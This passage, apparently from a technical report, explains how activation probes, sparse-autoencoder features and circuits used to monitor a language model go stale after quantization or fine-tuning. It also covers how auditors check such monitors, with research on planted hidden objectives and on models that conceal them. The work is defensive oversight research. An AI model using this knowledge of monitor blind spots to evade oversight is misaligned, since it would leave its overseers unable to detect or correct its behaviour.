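If the largest weight in a group is 1.27, quantizing to 8 bits gives steps of 0.01, so a weight of 0.30 stays the same. Quantizing to 4 bits gives steps of about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.36.

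An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train without changing the original ones. In the popular LoRA method (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The server can load the adapter from a separate file, or engineers can merge it into W. QLoRA, a variant, trains the adapter on top of quantized weights.

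Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A new base model often also has a different number of layers, so an entry that refers to "layer 18 of 32" may have no counterpart in the new model. If a company uses a model through an API, the provider could make either change without telling it.

The weights hash shows whether the weights file has changed, but the model can change in two ways without changing the main file. Some servers load 16-bit weights and round them only in memory, and an adapter can be stored in its own file. PRIV-03, the company's entry for its privacy probe, partly guards against this by recording the 16-bit form. A safer entry would list the hashes of the base weights and every adapter, along with the number format, and the server would check all three.

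A hash can also change when the model computes nearly the same thing as before, for example after someone merges an adapter into its weights. A mismatch therefore shows only that nobody has tested the entry on the current version. The entry should count as unverified until somebody repeats its tests, and as stale only if it fails them.

An API customer usually cannot compute a hash or record activations, but it can ask the provider to return a version identifier with every reply and to give notice of changes. It can also send the same prompts every day and compare the answers. If the answers clearly shift, the customer has reason to stop relying on the provider's entries, but steady answers are only weak evidence that the internals are unchanged.

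### How often probes go stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied the same probes to altered versions of each model. The probes covered four monitoring tasks: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and "refusal-compliance", which separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

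The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters (each tested both separately and merged), and one QLoRA adapter. Duan tested six layers and trained five probes for each combination of model, task and layer. Testing every probe after every update would give 2,880 results, but only 2,520 exist because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
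|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate file | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Privacy probes were the most fragile, losing at least 0.05 in 57.1% of their cells. The rate was 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These rates include quantization, which made up a third of the cells and rarely did any harm. The study's counts imply that between 82% and 86% of privacy probes lost at least 0.05 after an adapter update, a range more relevant to PRIV-03 than the overall 57.1%.

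Duan suggests that privacy probes depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad theme such as harmfulness. One of the adapters also trained the models to remove personal data, so it changed what the probes read. PRIV-03 starts from an AUC of 0.98, compared with a median of 0.85 in the study, which may give it more room to fall. It also reads the assistant's draft replies, while the main experiment used prompts. In a small check of 12 cells, probes on replies lost 0.08 and probes on prompts lost 0.03.

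Suppose the company's view had 40 probe entries with the same mix of tasks, layers and models as the study. The company should expect about 17 of them to lose at least 0.05 in AUC after a LoRA update (40 × 0.433), and fewer than one to lose that much after quantization (40 × 0.019 ≈ 0.8). If all 40 concerned personal data, about 33 or 34 would lose that much after the LoRA update. These are averages, and the real number could be much higher or lower because failures cluster in particular tasks and layers.

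More than 17 entries might be outdated, because a probe can perform worse at its threshold even when its AUC barely changes. For harmful requests, the median AUC loss across all updates was only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

The 2,520 cells also provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they come from two models and a handful of adapters, and the separate and merged versions of an adapter failed in almost exactly the same cells. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

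A partial replication supports the split but casts doubt on the ranking of tasks. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on XSTest, the set of prompts that Duan used for refusal-compliance, which Duan had found the most stable of the four tasks. After they fine-tuned two Qwen models on a few hundred examples of refusals, the probes' AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Quantization barely affected probes on the larger model but lowered AUC on the smaller one by up to 0.036, mostly at one layer, so a company should still spot-check its probes after quantization.

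### Why a probe can fail while the information survives

Suppose the activations are two numbers. Drafts that contain another customer's data have a high first number, so the probe is trained to use the first number. Fine-tuning then moves this information to the second number. The old probe now does no better than chance, but a new probe trained on the second number works as well as the old one did before fine-tuning.

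The changes in real models seem less extreme. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A linear probe could still read the information, but along a different direction. The study does not identify which directions moved or why.

A probe can also keep working when the model's representations shift substantially. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The successors were the developer's chat version and a "distilled" version fine-tuned on reasoning from a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

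Geometry explains part of this. A probe's score depends only on the part of h that lies along w. If the difference between the two classes rotates away from w by an angle θ, and nothing else changes, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. Tsatsos found that the probes kept more than this on the distilled models, 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore. Larger rotations did not come with larger losses, so an analyst cannot use the angle in place of a new test.

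These results look hard to reconcile with the losses on XSTest that Bakker and Louizos found. Tsatsos chose the layer where the classes separated best, while Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers, as Duan did for the overall rates. Findings from a carefully chosen layer may hold up better after updates, but this is a guess because the models, fine-tuning and text positions also differed.

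### Predicting and repairing failures

A company with thousands of probes might want to know which to retest first. Duan trained statistical models to predict each probe's loss from information available before the update, such as the task, the layer, the type of update, the probe's original AUC and the distance between the two classes. Duan compared these models with lookup tables that predict the average loss for similar cells.

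Scores are rank correlations, where 1 means that the predicted order is perfect. For a type of update absent from the training data, the predictor scored 0.72 and the best lookup table 0.58. For an unfamiliar trained model, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, a gain below the study's preset criterion for success. A company faces this second case with its own model unless it has records of earlier updates. In a test where only some cells could be rechecked, rechecking the 30% with the highest predicted risk found as many as 38 percentage points more of the failures than the alternatives did.

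The broadband company probably doesn't need a predictor. Retesting PRIV-03 means running 2,000 stored drafts through the trained model, which takes little enough compute that the company can retest every entry.

If a probe fails, the company can try to repair it without new labels. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions and fits a matrix A that turns each new list of activations h′ into something close to the old one. The old probe then reads the corrected activations:

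p = σ(w · (Ah′) + b) = σ((Aᵀw) · h′ + b).

In the second form, the repaired probe is another linear probe, with weights Aᵀw, so running it takes no more compute than running the original. In the example with two numbers, A would swap them back.

Duan tested realignment on a separate grid of 216 cells. It repaired all 111 cells that needed repair. A cell counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but the measured recoveries were well above it. For personal data, the repaired probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matrices fitted to shuffled pairs of activations, or chosen at random, made the results worse, so the repair depends on matching the two versions' activations for the same text.

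A repaired probe still needs a new entry. Suppose the company adds an adapter that gives the assistant a friendlier tone, and the monitor now catches 790 of the 1,000 staged disclosures instead of 930. Realignment might restore the order of the scores but shift them all up or down, so the analyst must choose a new threshold and count the hits again. Some of the test drafts should come from the updated assistant, since the stored ones have the old tone. The company must also keep the old weights, because it cannot fit A without them.

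### Monitors that work on more than one model

Several researchers have tried to build probes that can outlast the model they came from. Bakker and Louizos replace the raw activations with distances to a fixed set of example texts called anchors. Let g(x) be the activations for text x from all layers, joined into one long list, and let a₁, a₂, … be the anchors. The probe reads the angles

Rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ).

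Using 300 anchors always produces 300 numbers, whatever the size of the trained model. A probe can therefore move to a model with a different width and depth, as long as somebody runs the anchors through that model first.

On average within each kind of task, the moved probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUC that the same kind of probe achieved on the model it was trained on. But individual moves could fail badly. Moved probes that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct scored 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, while probes trained on that model scored 79%.

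The team also measured staleness after the fine-tuning on refusals. The table gives the change in AUC, in points, as a range over four fine-tuning settings.

| Trained model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, several layers | Anchored probe, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −3.3 to −4.2 | −4.0 to −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −0.1 to −1.2 | −6.5 to −13.0 |

Anchored probes that combined six layers held up well, but those that read a single layer made staleness worse on the larger model in all four settings. The benefit may therefore come largely from combining layers, but the experiment did not test this with an ordinary probe that read all six layers at once.

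Running the anchors through the updated model too, so that both sides of each comparison come from the same version, did not reliably reduce the losses. It roughly halved them for single-layer probes on the larger model, but six-layer probes did worse in several settings. On the smaller model, for example, one loss grew from 3.3 points to 5.8.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) got better results in November with a simpler method. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models, found the rotation that best aligned the activations, and rotated the probe to match. They tested 30 pairings of six models from four families. On three tasks where the label depends only on the prompt, such as spotting unsafe requests, the rotated probes kept about 95% or more of the above-chance AUC of probes trained directly on the new model. Across four tasks, the rotated probes beat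 the anchored probes by 0.11 to 0.19 AUC, depending on probe type.

More flexible maps reproduced the second model's activations more accurately than a rotation did, but they produced worse probes. These maps reduce their error on ordinary sentences by shrinking directions that vary little in such text, and a probe can depend partly on those directions. The matrix A in a repair could have the same problem, so the company should judge A by the probe's test results and not by how closely A reproduces the old activations.

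Transfer was much weaker when the label described the model's own behaviour. A probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user had an AUC of 0.82 on its original model and 0.62 after transfer to a new model. Different models change their answers on different prompts, so the old labels were often wrong for the new model.

Alpman and Altun advise retraining a probe whenever the labelled texts still exist, and transferring it only when the texts have been deleted or cannot be shared. The broadband company still has its 8,000 labelled drafts, so it should retrain. Whether a probe is retrained or transferred, its threshold needs to be set on local data. When the researchers set a threshold to give 5% false alarms on one kind of text, it gave 31% on another kind, prompts that were safe but sounded alarming.

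### Features after quantization and fine-tuning

Quantization seems to damage features more than it damages probes. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) kept one sparse autoencoder fixed and fed it activations from the original and quantized models on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its values from the two models had a correlation above 0.9. The table compares survival on Gemma-2-2B with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

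| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 12% | +46% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original did, but almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A company that approved the compressed model based on its perplexity would not have known that features in its inventory had changed. At 6 bits, every feature that did not survive still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with its old values, so these features were degraded but not destroyed. Features with high peak values survived most often, with 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks surviving at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

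The contrast with the probe results is probably smaller than it looks. This experiment used simple rounding, while the probe study included more careful methods that engineers use in practice. The tests also differ, because a probe only has to rank texts correctly, which it can do even with noisier activations. The company's 8-bit version would probably keep most of its inventory, but a 4-bit version would need a full check.

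After fine-tuning, an analyst can track each feature's average activity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes successive versions of a model through the same autoencoder and defines the drift of feature f as

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f(0) and ā_f(T) are its average values before and after training. The changes may be concentrated. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly affected a small subset of features at the layer it examined, so an analyst could start with the features that moved most.

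A feature's meaning can change in an update without any drift in its average activation. For example, it could be active on phone numbers before the update and on order numbers afterwards. In a similar finding described in the literature review by Tsatsos, features from base models stayed relevant in the chat versions but were active in different patterns, and the old autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The analyst therefore has to repeat the tests of the feature's name even when the drift is zero.

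### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Retesting the inventory cannot reveal a feature that the update added. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing, and a common tool for it is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations for the same text, computes a single list of feature values z, and reconstructs each model separately:

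ĥ₁ = D₁z and ĥ₂ = D₂z.

Each feature has one vector in D₁ and another in D₂. If its vector is long in D₂ and almost zero in D₁, the feature probably belongs only to the second model. The company could train a crosscoder on the model versions from before and after an update and read the labels of the features that appear only in the new version.

"Almost zero" requires a cut-off, and some training methods produce features that only seem to belong to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs and recommends it as a first step in finding unknown differences, followed by validation with other methods. Each new pair of models also needs a new crosscoder with new labels.

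### A reference atlas of features

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to avoid repeated labelling by training one dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four models and labelling it once. As in a crosscoder, the feature values z are computed from all four models' activations, and each model has its own decoder D.

To attach a new model, the analyst freezes the atlas and runs the same texts through the panel and the new model. The analyst then fits a single new matrix D*, so that D*z comes as close as possible to the new model's activations h*. The size of a feature's direction in D* shows how strongly the new model's activations follow that feature. What the atlas cannot reconstruct is the residual,

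r = h* − D*z,

and a second, smaller sparse autoencoder searches the residual for features that the panel lacks.

The values z are computed without the new model, so if the atlas feature for phishing is active on a text, this is a fact about the four panel models. Wu and Che therefore require further evidence, such as a strong direction in D* or the effect of an intervention, before they attribute an active feature to the new model. The analyst also has to run four extra models on every text.

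Wu and Che tested the residual by planting objectives in two models, Mistral and Qwen. They attached each model to an atlas trained without it and used LoRA adapters to teach it to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's astronomy, or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked residual features by how much more active they were in replies that showed the objective than in control replies. The top feature matched the planted objective in every run. On Mistral, the best match from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th on average, and the best from a crosscoder ranked 9th. Suppressing the top six residual directions while the models wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of replies to none.

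This is a good result for a known objective, but an auditor's task is usually harder. The ranking requires examples of the behaviour, so the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The residual autoencoders also trained on those transcripts, and in the one case with published counts, more than half of the training data came from replies on the planted topic. The competing methods trained on 400 million tokens. Some of the atlas's advantage may come from its training data rather than from subtracting the panel's features.

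The other main finding cannot be checked against a planted answer. Qwen fitted its atlas badly. When the researchers replaced Qwen's activations with the reconstruction, its next-token predictions changed about seven times as much as when Qwen was in the panel. The residual contained a group of features related to emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of its replies on social issues that used a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Its replies to 100 unrelated prompts did not change.

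The intervention is evidence that these features affect Qwen's answers on the tested prompts, but it does not show that the framing is peculiar to Qwen, because "outside the atlas" depends on which models are in the panel. All four panel models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che note that a panel with more closely related models might have placed the same features inside the atlas. A fault that every panel model shares would look normal, which is at least as serious a problem for an auditor. Each measure used only 20 prompts, with 50 replies per prompt and automatic scoring. The researchers have withheld the prompts, so a reader cannot simply repeat the test.

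An entry based on an atlas should therefore name the panel. When the company updates its model, it could include the earlier version in the panel, so that the residual would point to what the update added. Nobody seems to have tested this use, and a crosscoder trained on the two versions would be simpler.

### Whether circuits persist

There is much less evidence about circuits, and most of it concerns fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites encouraging work by Prakash and colleagues, who traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did the same job, but more strongly.

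*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests further training designed to concentrate a behaviour in few connections. Nearly all the connections that remained had already ranked high in the original model, typically within the top 13%. The original and further-trained models chose the same answer on about 96.5% of test examples. However, the weights on the remaining connections had changed, and according to the paper, overlap alone cannot show that the computation is the same. The training was also designed to preserve the behaviour, unlike ordinary fine-tuning.

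However, two chat models trained from the same base can refuse similar requests using different components. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests: imitating good answers, imitating answers with written reasoning, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head after plain imitation and a late MLP after training with reasoning. After training on pairs, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

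The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the training on pairs used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000. The general lesson for an entry still holds, because a company's updates will also differ in both method and data. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) adds that identifying the important components before fine-tuning did not predict how the mechanism would shift during it.

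None of these studies follows a circuit across model generations or measures how quantization affects it. With a new base model, it may not make sense to ask whether an individual component still plays the same role, since head 5 in layer 12 of the old model has no particular relation to head 5 in layer 12 of the new one. The company can carry over only broader claims, such as that a failed identity check turns disclosures into refusals, and it has to test them again.

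Comparing circuits before and after an update also needs a baseline. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, repeated searches on one unchanged model gave circuits that overlapped only partly. So if the circuits found for two versions overlap by 60%, the update may not have changed the circuit. The analyst should repeat the search several times on each version, and only conclude that the circuit has changed if the results differ more between versions than between repeated searches on the same version.

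### What each change should trigger

Duan recommends revalidating by default after any fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantization. This is sensible for probes, but the company should be stricter about quantization for features, especially below 8 bits. It has too little evidence about circuits to skip testing them after any change. It should run the tests on the new version before customers use it, because a monitor can become outdated with no visible sign.

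| Change | Probe entries | Feature entries | Circuit entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Retest every probe that a live monitor uses and a sample of the others, at the threshold in use. | Compare each listed feature's values before and after. Repeat the name tests if the correlation is below 0.9. | Repeat the main intervention. Treat the location as unverified until a new search. |
| Adapter, separate or merged | Retest all, starting with privacy probes. Retrain or realign those that fail, then set new thresholds. | Repeat the name tests, starting with the features that drifted most. Search for new features with a crosscoder. | Repeat the intervention and the search for backup components. |
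| Full fine-tuning | As for an adapter, with extra test texts written by the new version. | As for an adapter. Retrain the autoencoder if its reconstruction error has risen. | Search again with several analysis settings, and compare with repeated searches on the old version. |
| New base model | Write new entries. Retrain if the labelled texts exist, and otherwise transfer the probe and test it. | Write a new inventory, or attach the model to an atlas and name the panel. | Withdraw claims about location. Retest claims about effects. |
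| Suspected change behind an API | Mark as unverified until the provider identifies the version and repeats the tests. | The same. | The same. |

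## How an auditor checks the view

The broadband company can keep every entry current and still be wrong about its trained model, because the same people choose the tests, run them and write up the results. An auditor from outside that group, perhaps from a regulator or a specialist firm, decides how far readers can rely on each entry. Some checks take minutes and others take days of computing, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

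### Six checks

1. Form and links. The auditor confirms that the entry fills all nine fields, opens every link and runs the three correspondence rules. For PRIV-03, the entry on the privacy monitor, this shows whether the live threshold is still 0.80.
2. Identity of the weights. The auditor computes the hash from the files that the server loads, including any adapter. The company's log is not enough, because it may be out of date.
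3. Fresh data. The auditor first reruns the stored test drafts, then tests drafts that the auditor's own writers have produced.
4. Challenge. The auditor runs null baselines, such as shuffled labels, and repeats the analysis with other settings that a competent analyst could defend.
5. Omissions. The auditor looks for concerns, monitors and failed analyses that have no entry, and for behaviour that nobody has described.
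6. Verdict. The auditor records what survived, for which version and on what date.

The two parts of the third check catch different faults. Because the probe and the stored drafts are fixed, rerunning the probe on them should again flag almost exactly 930 of the 1,000 disclosures. If it flags 880, the company has misreported the result or supplied the wrong file. If it flags 930 but the rate is much lower on fresh drafts, the company reported its result honestly, but the test was too easy.

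Lan and colleagues use an invented audit of a medical study to show why the fourth check is necessary. In the study, a model reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The study's researchers used activation patching to argue that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors fix the model version and random seeds, read a sample of the prompts, confirm that changing the key symptoms makes the model's labels worse, and reproduce the main plots on new prompts. So far, the study holds up.

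The auditors then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several of the important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. An exact rerun would not reveal this mistake because it would use the same measure. For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.30, "non-urgent" 0.30 and all other words 0.40. After patching, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the model still doesn't prefer it to "non-urgent", so the logit difference is still zero.

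The auditor's methods need testing too. Lan and colleagues recommend trying a method on networks with known mechanisms before applying it to an opaque one. InterpBench is a public collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits.

### Four verdicts

The table defines the verdicts and shows how PRIV-03 could receive each one. The numbers are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the auditor might find for PRIV-03 |
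|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim passes over its whole stated scope, at the level that the concern requires. | The probe flags 560 of 600 fresh disclosures, with similar rates for chats about bills and about faults. |
| Supported in a narrower form | Part of the claim passes, and the auditor writes down that part. | The probe flags 288 of 300 disclosures in chats about bills, but only 225 of 300 in chats about faults. |
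| Stale | The claim holds for the version that the entry names and fails on the current one. | The server now loads an adapter for a friendlier tone. The probe flags 930 of 1,000 disclosures without the adapter and 790 with it. |
| Not checkable | The auditor cannot run a test that could show the claim to be false. | The company lets the auditor use the chat window but will not release the probe's scores. |

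In the second case, the probe catches 85.5% of all fresh disclosures, below the 90% the data-protection officer asked for. It catches 96% in chats about bills, so the auditor can support an entry limited to those chats. The officer's concern is still open for chats about faults, where the company needs a better probe or another safeguard.

A verdict of "not checkable" leaves open whether the claim is true, so a company should not count it as a pass. If a claim fails on the version that its entry names, the entry was never valid and gets none of the four verdicts. The company has to withdraw the entry, and the auditor's report should list the withdrawal.

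### What access each check needs

Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of five access levels, adapted from earlier work by Casper and colleagues. With behavioural access, an auditor sends queries and reads the replies. Outside-the-box access adds documents, such as system cards and architecture descriptions. Grey-box access includes activations, gradients or internal logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on secured hardware. White-box access covers the full weights, the training data and the training process. State-embedded access belongs to government bodies that inspect systems under their own legal powers, as in China.

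| Check | Lowest level that is usually enough |
|---|---|
| Form and links | Outside-the-box, including the monitor's configuration |
| Identity of the weights | Grey-box, if secured hardware computes the hash; otherwise white-box |
| Fresh data for a probe or feature | Grey-box |
| Fresh data for a circuit | Grey-box, with permission to change activations |
| Null baselines and other settings | Grey-box, plus the labelled data |
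| Comparison with the model before safety training | White-box |
| Omissions | Behavioural for a first search; white-box for a thorough one |

An auditor can sometimes refute an entry using queries alone. For example, the auditor could open two test accounts and try to make the assistant reveal one customer's address to the other. Every successful attempt is a disclosure that the monitor missed. When an attempt fails, the auditor can't tell from the queries whether the monitor stopped the reply or the assistant never drafted it, so they can't work out what share of disclosures the monitor catches.

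Outside evaluators mostly work at the lower levels. Seth and Sankarapu summarise the access four of them had under voluntary agreements with AI developers in 2024 and 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute sent queries and had grey-box access to some models. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, sent queries under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also received documents, and FAR.AI, which attacks safeguards, had some deeper access for specific purposes. None of the four routinely supplied internal evidence that another party could reproduce.

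Seth and Sankarapu compare this access with the evidence that governance instruments depend on. They rate Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the AI Act, which cover high-risk systems, as depending on evidence that independent verifiers cannot currently obtain at scale. The rating is partly a judgement, and its row is not among the four, out of 21, that they checked against the primary legal text. The rating also seems a little harsh, because Article 14 can be met with very weak evidence about a model's internals.

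### A pilot for outside verification

To narrow this gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with six rules:

- P1: The provider makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", which a test set under the verifier's control can decide. Their example is refusing detailed help with biological weapons.
- P2: Besides refusal rates, the provider supplies a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, a patching result that identifies the components behind it, and evidence that the direction or circuit emerged during safety training.
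- P3: The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. These are an AUC of 0.95 for the probe, an ablation effect of 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and any positive difference between the models before and after safety training. The parties may agree on stricter limits but not on looser ones.
- P4: The verifier repeats the work in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that runs the tests while keeping the weights sealed.
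- P5: The parties fix the computing budget beforehand, for example at one day on an H100, a data-centre processor.
- P6: The verifier publishes a report whether or not the evidence can be reproduced.

Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe full patching on models above 405 billion parameters as aspirational, because current secured hardware cannot run models that large without prohibitive overhead.

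P3 and P6 are the best parts of the design, since they stop the provider from negotiating a weak test or hiding a bad result. The thresholds are less convincing. PRIV-03 would pass the first threshold with an AUC of 0.98, despite its many false alarms. Any positive difference passes the third, even one due to chance. That threshold also suits only claims about what safety training added. A model may have learned to represent phone numbers long before that training, and a monitor that reads this information can still work well.

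Under P4 and P5, the verifier can do little of the fourth check. Because the verifier follows the provider's published code, the rerun would repeat a poor choice of metric. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed nearly ten GPU-hours to find each circuit. At that rate, one day of computing allows about two searches, too few to test whether a claim depends on the settings. A fixed budget does protect the provider from a verifier who keeps searching until something fails. One compromise would be to reserve part of the budget for settings that the verifier chooses.

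### Checklists and well-written explanations

Lan and colleagues want auditors to have shared guidelines, and their tables list fourteen pitfalls, each with a remedy. Most correspond to tests that an entry's author should already have run, but two are easy to miss. Automated labelling can produce sensible names for features even in a network with random weights, so an auditor should run the labelling method on such a network for comparison. People also tend to describe a network's internals as if they had human motives. "These heads hide the customer's address" should become "removing these heads raises the rate of disclosure from 2% to 9%", if that is what the experiment found.

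They also propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers keep testing and discussing a result after it is published. Failed replications, small corrections and partial results rarely become papers, and many are scattered across forums and chat servers. One forum comment, for example, reported that a stricter test of the indirect object circuit recovered only fractions of the original effect. The proposed platform would attach such a comment to the claim itself. It would also list the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn the claim's followers if any of these turned out to be false. Such a warning would help an auditor whose verdict relies on a method that later proves faulty. The platform has no community of users yet.

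The proposal would also turn evidence into grades. For a claim that a circuit is minimal, the software would take in facts such as how much performance drops when an analyst removes each edge, combine them through weighted logical rules into a score between 0 and 1, and convert the score into a letter grade using cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. Lan and colleagues intend people to check the result. A grade is useful for sorting hundreds of entries, but the data-protection officer cannot tell from a B whether the cause is a narrow scope or an old model version, which the four verdicts show.

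The simplest tool in the proposal is a checklist that a language model fills in. The model reads a written explanation of a circuit and checks whether the text gives clear evidence on ten points, including necessity, held-out data, null baselines and random seeds. In the published example, a toy explanation of the indirect object circuit satisfies eight points. It fails on repeated seeds and on whether the circuit would change if the analyst removed equally unimportant parts in a different order.

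The tool checks only the text, so it can give a tick to the sentence "The result was stable over five seeds" even if nobody ran five seeds. Lan and colleagues do not test how often the tool approves false explanations, but their medical example suggests that it could. The invented study had causal experiments, sound baselines and a successful rerun, but its central claim was still wrong. The dispute over group arithmetic is a real case, because both accounts had experimental support and had passed peer review.

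A checklist is informative only if true entries pass it more often than false ones. Suppose half of all entries are true, and 80% of true entries and 70% of false ones pass. A pass raises the probability that an entry is true from 50% to only 53%. If instead 80% of true entries and 10% of false ones pass a rerun on fresh data, a pass raises the probability to 89%.

Researchers could measure these rates with InterpBench. For each network, they would write a true and a false account of the circuit, each in a thorough and a sketchy version, and run the tool on all four. If the thorough false account scored higher than the sketchy true one, the tool would be scoring the writing over accuracy. Until someone runs this experiment, an auditor can use the checklist to find gaps, such as a missing seed test, and question the company about them, but a ticked item doesn't remove the need for the rerun.

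### Searching for what the view omits

For the fifth check, the auditor first compares the recorded concerns with the entries, and the monitors on the server with those in the view. Any mismatch is easy to see, but a behaviour that nobody has recorded is much harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied this harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Seth and Sankarapu describe their contest as a blind game between a red team and blue teams. Teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team with neither the tools nor the data. The better-equipped teams also had weights, activations and held-out examples of concealment, a combination that independent verifiers do not normally get.

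The result is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but the game differed from most audits in that there was certainly something to find.

An auditor who finds nothing needs to estimate how often the audit detects objectives that were planted as a test. Ten planted objectives are too few for a precise estimate. If colleagues who do not know what was planted find eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 44% to 97%.

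### Proofs of performance

For some small networks, an auditor can replace sampling with a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs are possible, so the team could run them all and prove each network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The team then shortened the proof by using an explanation of how the network works, which is roughly that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

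The program that tested explanations of the group-arithmetic networks used the same approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) writes such a program as V(θ, E), where θ stands for the weights and E for the explanation:

V(θ, E) ≤ true accuracy.

This guarantee holds even if E is wrong, because the program assumes that everything E leaves unexplained does as much harm as possible. A vague or mistaken explanation therefore gives a low minimum, however well written it is. The auditor has to trust the program and its mathematics but not the analyst.

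| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the head does | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more, because the explanation is not fully faithful to the network and the small parts it leaves out add up. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation the main obstacle to larger proofs.

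*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) contains a formula that shows how quickly the errors can grow. If a layer can magnify an existing error by up to K and the explanation adds a new error e, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the limit on the error after 12 layers is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error from a single layer. The real error may be tiny, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

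To avoid writing each proof by hand, the same paper replaces the human explanation with a crosscoder that reads all the layers of one network. In principle, this gives a proof for any network with such a crosscoder, but the errors are too large for a useful guarantee about a whole model. The method gives useful bounds only within single MLP layers. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters.

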